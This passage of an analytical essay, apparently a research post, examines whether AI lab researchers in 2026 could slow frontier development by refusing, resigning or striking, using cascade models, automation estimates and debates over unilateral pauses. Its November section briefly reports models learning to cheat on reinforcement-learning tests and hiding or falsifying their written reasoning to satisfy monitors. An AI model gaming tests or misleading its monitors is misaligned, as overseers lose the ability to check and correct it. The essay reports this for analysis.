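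This sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, a common charge against AI companies that talk about extinction, but it doesn't make the warning correct. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pressing on.

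Coxon accused people in the industry of preference falsification, though he didn't use the term. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on Anthropic's internal chat, where one employee wrote that staff had all been voicing these fears and that the only difference was that they had now become public. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google told the New York Times that staff had been using encrypted chats and private dinners to organise efforts to raise awareness of the risks. Some had urged senior executives to pause development.

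This may help explain why Coxon's colleagues didn't leave after he did. In the cascade models, a public act is powerful when it reveals doubts that people have hidden from each other. Coxon's post revealed a great deal to the public, but probably much less to colleagues who had already heard his concerns over dinner. They may still not have known how many others would be willing to stop.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

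Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon the same night. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

People at other companies also spoke up that month. Mikita Balesni of OpenAI put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent. Jasmine Wang, also at OpenAI, responded to Coxon's resignation by warning about speeding towards AI that improves itself. Her colleague Daniel Selsam wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to test them. At Google DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch said he was worried about human extinction.

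These statements took more courage than signing the July letter. The employees who made them used their own names, described the danger bluntly, and in some cases criticised their employers. There may well have been a small cascade of public statements in September, each making the next less risky. But the employees kept working, and Hubinger's praise for Anthropic's efforts suggests that he thought the work was worth doing.

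It is unclear how many others agreed. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks many employees of frontier companies share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority. Lambert, an AI researcher himself, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He thinks many people at these companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how outsiders see AI, and that working there distorts their judgement of technical progress. If he is right, a dozen worried colleagues are weaker evidence of danger than a dozen people who reached the same view independently.

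### A cascade of attention

Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within a day, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total at 169 million by September 13. That is about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's similar post got when he left OpenAI in 2024. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril," and his post got about a million views.

Coxon's post spread widely, although he was less senior than some of the people who had quit before him and his argument wasn't new. Lichtenberg thinks the public had become more receptive, partly because of growing opposition to data centres, which had reached a majority of Americans only that year. Lambert points to the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal. Lambert suspects, without proof, that Coxon asked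 AI safety groups to share the post, but doesn't believe anyone expected it to spread so far.

Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg compares the episode to an availability cascade, a process that Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not the evidence has changed. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

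Sharing a post takes a second and risks almost nothing, so people will do it after seeing the post from one contact. Resigning demands much more, so people want confirmation from several others first. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore weak evidence of how many of his colleagues were close to leaving. A researcher at Anthropic may have seen the post dozens of times in a day, but would have learned of only one resignation from it.

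### The chief executives agree

According to paddo, Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also published an essay calling for industry-wide pacing to give companies time to build effective safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a post two days before Coxon's, calling for voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules on every company. Sam Altman praised his proposal for industry-wide limits.

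Wright reports that President Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "HOAX" that would help China. At the end of September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", and the companies kept training more powerful models.

When a chief executive shares employees' fears about AI, they could be less afraid to speak, because a manager can hardly punish them for repeating what the chief executive has written. But they could also have less reason to act. The Google employees who opposed the Pentagon deal knew that management was against them. Anthropic's chief executive shared much of his employees' fear and said that only joint action by companies and governments would work, so those who believed him had a reason to stay and wait for it.

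### Did anyone follow him out?

Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", but he didn't explicitly ask his colleagues to resign. Most of those who responded called for different conditions, as the counts below show.

| Action | People | What they risked |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the July letter | More than 1,300 | Very little where the employer had endorsed it |
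| Voicing similar fears by name in September, while staying | At least seven | Their standing at work, and possibly their jobs |
| Resigning publicly over the danger in September | One | Salary and unvested shares |

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes several forms of protest by researchers but no resignation apart from Coxon's. Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October, but over military contracts. Other people may have left quietly or refused particular projects without telling anyone outside the company, but a cascade is unlikely to go far if nobody can see it.

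Some departures in 2026 had nothing to do with refusing dangerous work. CNN (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February over its advertising strategy. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in July, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Around the time the July letter appeared, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes these moves as part of a wider struggle to retain staff. Counting every departure as a refusal would therefore greatly exaggerate how many people refused.

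Even a second resignation over safety would have been weak evidence of a cascade. Lichtenberg lists five prominent departures linked to safety between May 2023 and September 2026, or about one every eight months: Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, Leike, Sharma and Coxon. If departures happened independently at that rate, the chance of at least one more in any three months would be about 30 percent. Three or four resignations in quick succession, by people who said they were following Coxon, would be much harder to explain by chance.

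The lack of resignations is also only weak evidence that nobody was willing to act. Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut, when many of his colleagues had an unusually strong financial reason to stay. Companies often bar employees from selling shares for several months after a listing, so some people who want to leave may wait until 2027. Others may want to refuse without resigning, and his departure didn't come with a plan for that.

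Google's Project Maven petition led to about one resignation for every 330 signatures. The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, led to at most one for every 1,300, and that counts Coxon's resignation, which the letter probably didn't cause. The Maven signers had asked their employer to cancel a contract, and it at first refused. The signers of the July letter had asked a government for help, with their employers' approval, so they had no refusal to resign over. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that AI researchers are less committed than Google's staff were in 2018.

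### What the researchers changed

Researchers were more successful at changing their companies' politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI to work with state lawmakers rather than resist regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits.

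The researchers had this influence because people with their skills were scarce. Companies had offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep them. Researchers could influence their managers without leaving, because the managers could imagine what would happen if they left. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

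OpenAI disputes this account of its motives. A spokesperson said that the pace of its own technological progress ultimately drives its policy. Curi says executives were also reacting to public hostility and safety incidents, and wanted to shape the regulation they expected anyway. The cancelled donation is the clearest sign of the researchers' influence, since they had criticised that group, but even in that case politics may have mattered more.

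All these concessions were about lobbying and law. They were small for OpenAI compared with halting a training run, so they don't show whether its researchers could get it to halt one. A manager who gives up a $25 million donation to keep a valuable team happy might still let that team leave rather than give up a new model.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and that their violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Journal reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz,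 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

All three had been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks. On September 11, less than three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

The timing looks suspicious, but it is consistent with OpenAI's explanation. A company whose models can break into other organisations has good reason to control information about them, and people alarmed about safety may be more likely than others to take concerns to an outside evaluator. Other OpenAI employees had criticised the company or called for a slowdown, and there is no public evidence that it dismissed the three for their opinions.

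Their colleagues had to decide what to do without knowing whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one. An employee who believed OpenAI would conclude that she could safely post but not share documents. One who suspected a pretext would conclude that both were dangerous and wait for more people to speak before she did. If even a fifth of the staff thought a pretext likely, the dismissals would have raised some people's thresholds, whatever OpenAI had intended.

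The dismissals also removed three people who had been willing to speak early. In the invented company of 100 researchers described earlier, removing one of three instigators stopped a refusal that would otherwise have reached 38 people. OpenAI is much larger and has other outspoken employees, so the loss of three may have mattered less. But people who go first are rare, and a company can lose them through ordinary disciplinary decisions as well as retaliation.

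### The arguments of November

By late November, the argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI had moved to whether the companies should release their newest models at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

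The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can also teach it to cheat on them, and more capable models are better at cheating. Second, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but the most advanced models were showing less of it and sometimes gave a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

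Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew about the models feared that their leaders would put profits first. The people who spoke to Mills did so anonymously, although Hubinger and others had made their criticisms under their own names two months earlier. The dismissals at OpenAI may have made them more careful, but employees also have ordinary reasons not to discuss unreleased products openly. Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish how many employees agree with them, and a colleague who is waiting for others to act can't tell which coworkers spoke to Mills.

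OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had already cancelled a model, Astra 6.1, for being unreliable and often ignoring instructions. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". After the company went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. These delays are more than the July letter alone achieved. But managers decided on them, and the safety failures that alarmed employees also gave managers their own reasons to delay.

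Employees who want to keep a model inside the company are asking for something different from those who want to stop training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which is the danger the July signers described. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers on a project object only to releasing the model, while another 20 object to training it and would each stop once 30 people had refused to train. The 40 would refuse to prepare a release but would go on training the next model. The 20 would keep training too, because there would never be 30 refusals, even though 60 of the 100 objected to what the company was doing.

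## Would a refusal slow the work or only move it?

Refusing slows a project only if no other person or AI system can do the work. An employer can assign the work to other staff, a rival company or country can build the same thing, and AI systems can increasingly do the work themselves. If more colleagues join the refusal, the employer has a harder time replacing them, but a competitor abroad can still go ahead.

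### Other staff

The best AI researchers are scarce and expensive to replace. Curi reports that companies also offer them favourable vesting schedules, which can make it cheaper to leave early.

High pay is an imperfect guide to how much progress depends on someone, though. If a researcher can put her company two weeks ahead of its rivals, that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company, but a two-week delay might matter very little to somebody worried about extinction.

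A shortage of people who can do the work is also temporary. If ten people refuse and their replacements need six months to learn the job, the refusal slows the project for six months and then has no further effect, unless the replacements refuse too.

Companies can redirect computing power as well as people. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI saw early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, so it restricted work on the model to more secure environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent over the following week. But researchers used the idle chips for extra work on other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

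This was one week and one type of training, and the cause was a security rule rather than a refusal. Still, a team that refused to work on one model would free up chips in the same way. The team would have some success if it only wanted to hold back the most dangerous model, but it would do very little to slow AI development as a whole.

### Rival companies and countries

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In a discussion under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), StanislavKrym gives an example of the gap with Chinese models. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on an index of AI capabilities from the research group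 Epoch AI. The first American model to score higher, GPT-5.5 Pro, did so on April 23, six months earlier.

These gaps limit how long a refusal at one company can delay the whole field. If every researcher at the leading company stops work and its nearest rival is three months behind, the refusal delays the most advanced AI by at most three months, however long it lasts, because the rival will have caught up by then. If researchers at all the American companies stop, the limit is between six and twelve months.

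The true delay could be longer, because followers learn from leaders, for example through distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Without a leader to copy, they would have to make the next advances themselves. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies are starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. On the other hand, a company that stops could lose customers to its rivals, who could spend the extra revenue on chips.

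Abu Baker argues that the United States could slow down for about a month without risking its lead, so a slowdown could begin with only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Both could be right, because a month's slowdown may be safe but far too short to solve the technical problems, though it might get negotiations started.

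The delay also depends on which work people refuse. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic also promised to try to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. In Lifland's model, keeping to this rule while AI research accelerates would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

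These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are even roughly right, researchers could achieve more by refusing to let each new model work on its successors for two weeks than the pretraining team could by walking out for six weeks.

### AI systems

By mid-August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or 24.8 hours, for every day that a member of the research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the figure as more than three days of research output, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it measures how long agents run. An hour spent on a dead end counts as much as an hour that leads to a discovery.

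Success rates are more informative. In November, OpenAI reported that when people gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent of them (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they think agents can handle, so agents would probably complete a smaller share of all tasks of that length.

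Agents also need human help. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

A refusal may not be able to slow the work for much longer. OpenAI believes it already has an AI equivalent to a research intern, and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Abu Baker therefore proposes that technical staff across the industry strike for between two weeks and a month, and warns that the next six to twelve months might be the last chance for a strike to work.

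### If half the staff stopped

A simple model shows how automation could weaken a refusal. Let *H* be the amount of human effort going into research and *R* the rate of progress. Suppose that:

*R* = *k* × *H*^*α*

Here *k* is a constant, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much progress depends on people. Halving the staff halves the rate of progress if *α* is 1 and has no effect if *α* is 0. The table shows the rate of progress after some of the staff stop working, as a percentage of the original rate.

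| Share of staff who stop | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 63% |

If half the staff went on strike for a month, the company would lose about nine days of progress if *α* were 0.5, and about four days if it were 0.2. To halve the rate of progress, 75 percent of the staff would have to stop work at an *α* of 0.5, and 97 percent at 0.2.

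Automation lowers *α* by reducing the number of tasks that people do. Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, and halving the effort on any one multiplies the rate of progress by 0.5^0.1, or about 0.93. If people do five of the tasks and AI does the rest, halving the staff multiplies the rate by 0.5^0.1 five times, which gives 0.5^0.5, so *α* is 0.5. If AI takes over three more tasks, people do only two, and *α* falls to 0.2.

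Nobody has measured *α* for AI research, and it can't be calculated from the 46 percent figure. The calculation also assumes that the agents keep working at the same pace after people leave. If every agent needs a person to direct it, halving the staff would also halve the agents' work, and progress would fall by half, as if nothing had been automated.

The formula could also be wrong if one task holds up all the others. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks. Suppose each new result takes eight hours of coding and two hours of a researcher's judgement. If AI takes over the coding, each researcher can handle five times as many results. But every result still needs a researcher's judgement, so halving the number of researchers halves the output.

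Computing power can be a bottleneck too. If a company has enough chips to test 40 results a day and enough staff to judge 100, half of the staff could leave without slowing the work. A refusal could therefore remain powerful through years of automation and then suddenly lose its effect, either because AI learns to judge results or because chips become the limit.

### Losing the people others depend on

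The formula assumes that every researcher contributes equally. If ten of 100 researchers stop and *α* is 0.5, the company keeps 95 percent of its rate of progress. But if those ten account for half of the effective effort, perhaps because only they know how to rescue a failing training run, losing them is like losing half the staff, and the rate falls to 71 percent of its original level. Turner's guess about whose resignations Google would care about follows the same reasoning.

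AI agents may widen these differences. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using a little over $600 of computing a day to run agents, while one at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. If heavy users are also the most productive, their refusal would stop a lot of work by agents along with their own. But spending is a poor measure of productivity, and a colleague might take over a refuser's agents much faster than a new employee could learn the refuser's job.

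An organiser who needs to slow a project may therefore do better with a few of these people than with a large majority. The majority may still matter, since the key people may not join until it does.

### Stopping unilaterally

Even if a refusal would slow a company down, people who fear AI disagree about whether it should. In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander coined the term SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to describe a position he opposes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. It covers companies, employees and countries that take the problem of aligning AI seriously:

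- Companies should stop even if they expect others to keep racing.
- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries continue.

Alexander objects that SURA comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He does support a global pause, which he calls Plan A. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one character proposes a mutual pause and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. But Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, and wants to protect a fallback called Plan C.

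Plan C depends on the most careful companies being ahead. In Vitalik Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the careful companies race to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They use their lead to make one system as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If careful people quit, the lead may shrink and fewer people will remain to insist on using it for safety. Alexander also thinks SURA makes even a global pause less likely.

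His argument is harder to apply to one employee than to a whole company. If an employee is easy to replace, her leaving barely slows the company, so it barely helps a worse competitor. If she is hard to replace, her leaving slows the company and helps the competitor. She can't consistently believe both that leaving would change nothing and that it would let a worse competitor win the race.

If a safety researcher quit and her replacement cared less about safety, the company would work just as fast but more recklessly. Abu Baker thinks companies need alignment research to make their models more useful, so a strike by safety researchers alone could slow them down. But the strike would also interrupt the work most likely to make those models safe, which is one reason people disagree about whether safety staff should quit.

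Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, and considers this Alexander's strongest point, but he doesn't think it settles what any one person should do. Plan C might collapse if everyone who took alignment seriously quit. But he expects a moderate amount of quitting and public warning to help more than it hurts, even under Plan C, though he isn't certain. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue.

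### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a leading company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities, ask others to do the same, and resume if they don't. During the pause, its staff would work on alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. The company could define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry.

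Some numbers show how much difference an end date can make. Dearnaley explains Anthropic's reluctance to stop alone by supposing that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it, and only 60 percent if someone else does. Suppose a joint pause would raise the chance to 95 percent. Let *q* be the probability that Anthropic's stopping causes everyone else to stop, and assume that there will otherwise be no joint pause. Stopping for good is a better bet than continuing if:

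95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80

This requires *q* to be above 57 percent. Suppose instead that Anthropic stops for only a few weeks. If nobody follows, it resumes with a smaller lead and a 78 percent chance of a good outcome. Replacing 60 with 78 in the formula lowers the required *q* to 12 percent. The figures of 95 and 78 are invented, but the required *q* falls whenever a failed pause lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than giving up the race would. Ana's choice in the assurance game changed similarly when refusing alone became less risky.

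Irving doubts that a promise to pause if the others do would be easier to arrange, though it might seem even safer for a company. The company would have to decide whether the others had really paused, and the evidence is likely to be ambiguous.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic's six-week delay came when the company had finished pretraining some models and was about to use its chips for the next stage of training anyway. Dearnaley points out that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had done its part, and Anthropic could reply that an involuntary delay doesn't count.

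Lifland recommends something similar for the United States. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

A strike with an end date serves the same purpose for employees. Abu Baker's strikers would spend the strike on lobbying and policy, then go back to work and threaten to strike again if nothing had changed. They might lose a month's pay, and their employer would lose at most a month of its lead, so even a researcher who agrees with Plan C could consider joining.

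### Is it surrender to stop first?

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He believes people should follow rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them, an idea he credits partly to Alexander's essays from the 2010s. In one of those essays, Alexander recommends reasoned debate because it favours whoever is right, while violence works equally well for both sides. Like violence, racing to build powerful AI works for anyone, whatever their intentions. Buterin concludes that Plan C amounts to an openly nationalistic race, since both start from the belief that "we are the good guys".

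*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. His first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think people should pressure the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

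Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped one of the two groups should reward the other or arrest its members too. In another, a company stops working on AI safety and starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

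These analogies differ mainly in what happens when the better side withdraws. If Ukraine's soldiers deserted, Russia would win the war, since someone has to win it. A doomsday device doesn't have to be built, so the world is safer if one of two builders stops, unless the other was certain to finish anyway. In that case, stopping only changes who finishes first. Much of this moral dispute therefore depends on replaceability. If someone expects superintelligence to arrive on almost the same date whatever her company does, she has reason to care most about who builds it. She has more reason to stop if she thinks the company's withdrawal could delay superintelligence by a year or shock governments into acting.

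Both positions have a practical weakness. As the assurance game shows, a rule that would be excellent if everybody followed it can be disastrous for the first person to try it. Alexander's approach can fail when everyone follows it, because every company can see itself as the lesser evil. Four companies could each race to keep the other three from winning, without any of them thinking it is responsible for the race.

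### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. His example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad partly because its most demanding customers had switched to trucks and stopped complaining.

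Similarly, if the researchers most worried about safety resign from an AI company, management could win internal arguments more easily, even though the company has lost valuable staff. The resignations may also reassure managers that the remaining staff are content.

Researchers who object from inside a company have more influence when managers think they might leave, and they can repeat that threat for as long as they stay. Curi reports that any deal AI companies make with the government, with each other or internationally will also have to satisfy their leading scientists. Researchers had already complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon.

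A LessWrong post from September 2025 discusses people who join AI companies to make them safer but think the race is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or in humans losing control of their future. It argues that they should openly oppose the current approach to AI development and support a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). The Anthropic employees who backed Coxon did part of this a year later when they described the danger without leaving.

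Speaking up can also become ineffective. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections they expected and didn't have to act on. The dissenters could tell themselves that they were doing good by staying, and the administration could tell itself that it had heard both sides. An AI company that prides itself on open debate could treat its safety researchers the same way.

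### What a resignation does to the next refusal

Resignations also change the thresholds of the group that remains. In the invented company of 100 researchers, three instigators start a refusal that grows to 38 people. Suppose two of the three instigators had resigned before it began.

If colleagues no longer count the two instigators who left, the remaining one refuses alone. The next five people are still waiting for three refusals, so the cascade stops at one. If colleagues still count the two who left, the total is three and the cascade reaches 38 as before. Only 36 of those 38 still work at the company, but the 62 people who haven't refused are no less likely to respond.

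Colleagues can count a resignation as a refusal only if they know why the person left. Someone who leaves quietly, as Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, adds nothing to their count. A public explanation helps, but people forget it over time, and new employees may never have met the person who gave it.

Colleagues could also give a resignation extra weight because it is a large sacrifice. Suppose that one of the two instigators who resigned left silently, while the other left publicly and influenced colleagues as much as two people turning down a project. The one who left publicly and the instigator who stayed would then count as three refusers, and the cascade could go ahead.

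A large wave of resignations can make a later refusal much harder. Suppose that all 38 people who refuse a project resign over it. A year later the company starts a more dangerous project, which lowers the thresholds of the 62 who stayed from 50 to 25. Still, nobody refuses, because none of them will go first. If the original 38 had stayed and refused the second project as well, all 62 would have joined them.

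People who leave can still influence a refusal from outside by speaking to journalists and politicians, as Coxon did, and their example may influence people at other companies where they have friends. Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that quitting a major AI company while raising the alarm works. The public response to Coxon supports the view that it draws attention, but the people best placed to refuse the next project are those who still work at the company.

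## What could make it safer to join?

An employer has more power over people who refuse and stay than over people who have already left. It can stop their pay, dismiss them and keep their unvested shares. Pledges, funds, unions and laws can reduce these risks, although the laws protect people who give warnings much more than people who refuse to work.

### What a refuser can lose

Walking out costs far less than losing the job. Suppose a researcher earns $25,000 a month and will receive $2 million in shares if she stays for a few more years. If she walks out for three months and returns, she loses $75,000. If the company dismisses her, she loses the shares too. With a 10 percent chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $275,000, of which $200,000 comes from the risk to her shares.

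Donors could replace three months' pay for 100 such strikers with $7.5 million, but replacing their shares would take $200 million. A strike fund would therefore help people without savings, but making dismissal unlikely matters more for the best-paid staff.

Dismissal is especially serious for foreign staff. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, the proposal for a conditional pledge, cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere. Some of them now have citizenship or permanent residence. Those on work visas don't lose their legal status just by joining a strike, but if they lose their jobs, they have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A nonprofit research organisation could offer to sponsor them, but it would have to give them real work and might need to hire dozens of people at once.

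Refusing can also damage an employee's reputation. Future employers may worry that she will stop work again, and they may hear only her old employer's account of why she left. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October disputed the company's account in an open letter. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that they warned the firings may have a "chilling" effect on other employees.

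### Contracts that limit speech

Until 2024, OpenAI used equity to keep former employees quiet. Its paperwork for new employees required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or lose even the equity they had already earned. The release also banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the ban existed, though its name sounded like a routine waiver of legal claims.

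The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in May 2024. The discussion *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes her description of the agreement as "extremely restrictive". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign it, although he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. After Piper's report, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the ban.

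The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They argued that accountability depended on insiders because governments barely regulated AI, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). They asked companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let employees raise concerns anonymously. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

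Contracts that silence people also make a refusal less likely to spread, because colleagues may never learn why someone left.

### A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign

The conditional pledge, which appeared on LessWrong in May 2026, would let people show that they are willing to refuse before they risk anything much. It would work like this:

1. Organisers survey employees of frontier AI companies. They ask whether people would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them.
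2. Using the answers, the organisers choose two numbers, *N* and *K*. Each signer promises to stop advancing AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every company on the list sign.
3. A secure website checks each signer's real name and employer, but keeps the names secret.
4. The website publishes a running count for each company without identifying it, such as 27 at one and 98 at another.
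5. If every company reaches *N*, the website publishes the names and the walkout begins.

In the assurance game described earlier, Ana gets −3 if she refuses and Ben keeps working. Under a pledge that binds them only if both sign, signing gets her 1 if Ben also signs and 0 if he doesn't, so she has no reason not to sign.

Real signers would still take two risks. Their names could leak early, or the others could back out once the pledge takes effect. Nobody can force the others to walk out, and by then each signer's employer knows who she is. The website could reduce the second risk by asking all signers to confirm a few days before it publishes any names, and cancelling the walkout if too few do.

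The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner, because it would ask identifiable people about sensitive opinions and plans. The proposal also has no safe way to check where people work. If the website sends a message to a work email address, the employer may see it. An offer letter that the company emailed to a private address usually carries a digital signature that could prove the company sent it, but this would prove only that the company made the person an offer, and she may have left since.

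The public count could be valuable even if the walkout never happens, because it would measure how many researchers are willing to make a sacrifice. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that even a failed pledge would help, by showing that governments can't rely on the industry to regulate itself. This is too optimistic, because politicians could just as easily conclude from a count of 12 that researchers aren't very worried.

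A low early count could also discourage people who would otherwise sign, as instant feedback seemed to do in the colour game. The organisers could instead keep every count secret until a fixed date or until it passed some minimum.

### The price of requiring every company

The proposal covers seven companies, two of them Chinese. Requiring enough signatures at all seven reassures signers that they won't hand the lead to a rival. It also means that too few signatures at any one company would stop the walkout everywhere.

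Suppose each company independently has a 60 percent chance of reaching *N*. The chance that all seven do is 0.6 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 3 percent. The odds improve quickly if the pledge needs fewer companies:

| Companies that must reach *N* | Chance of success |
|---|---|
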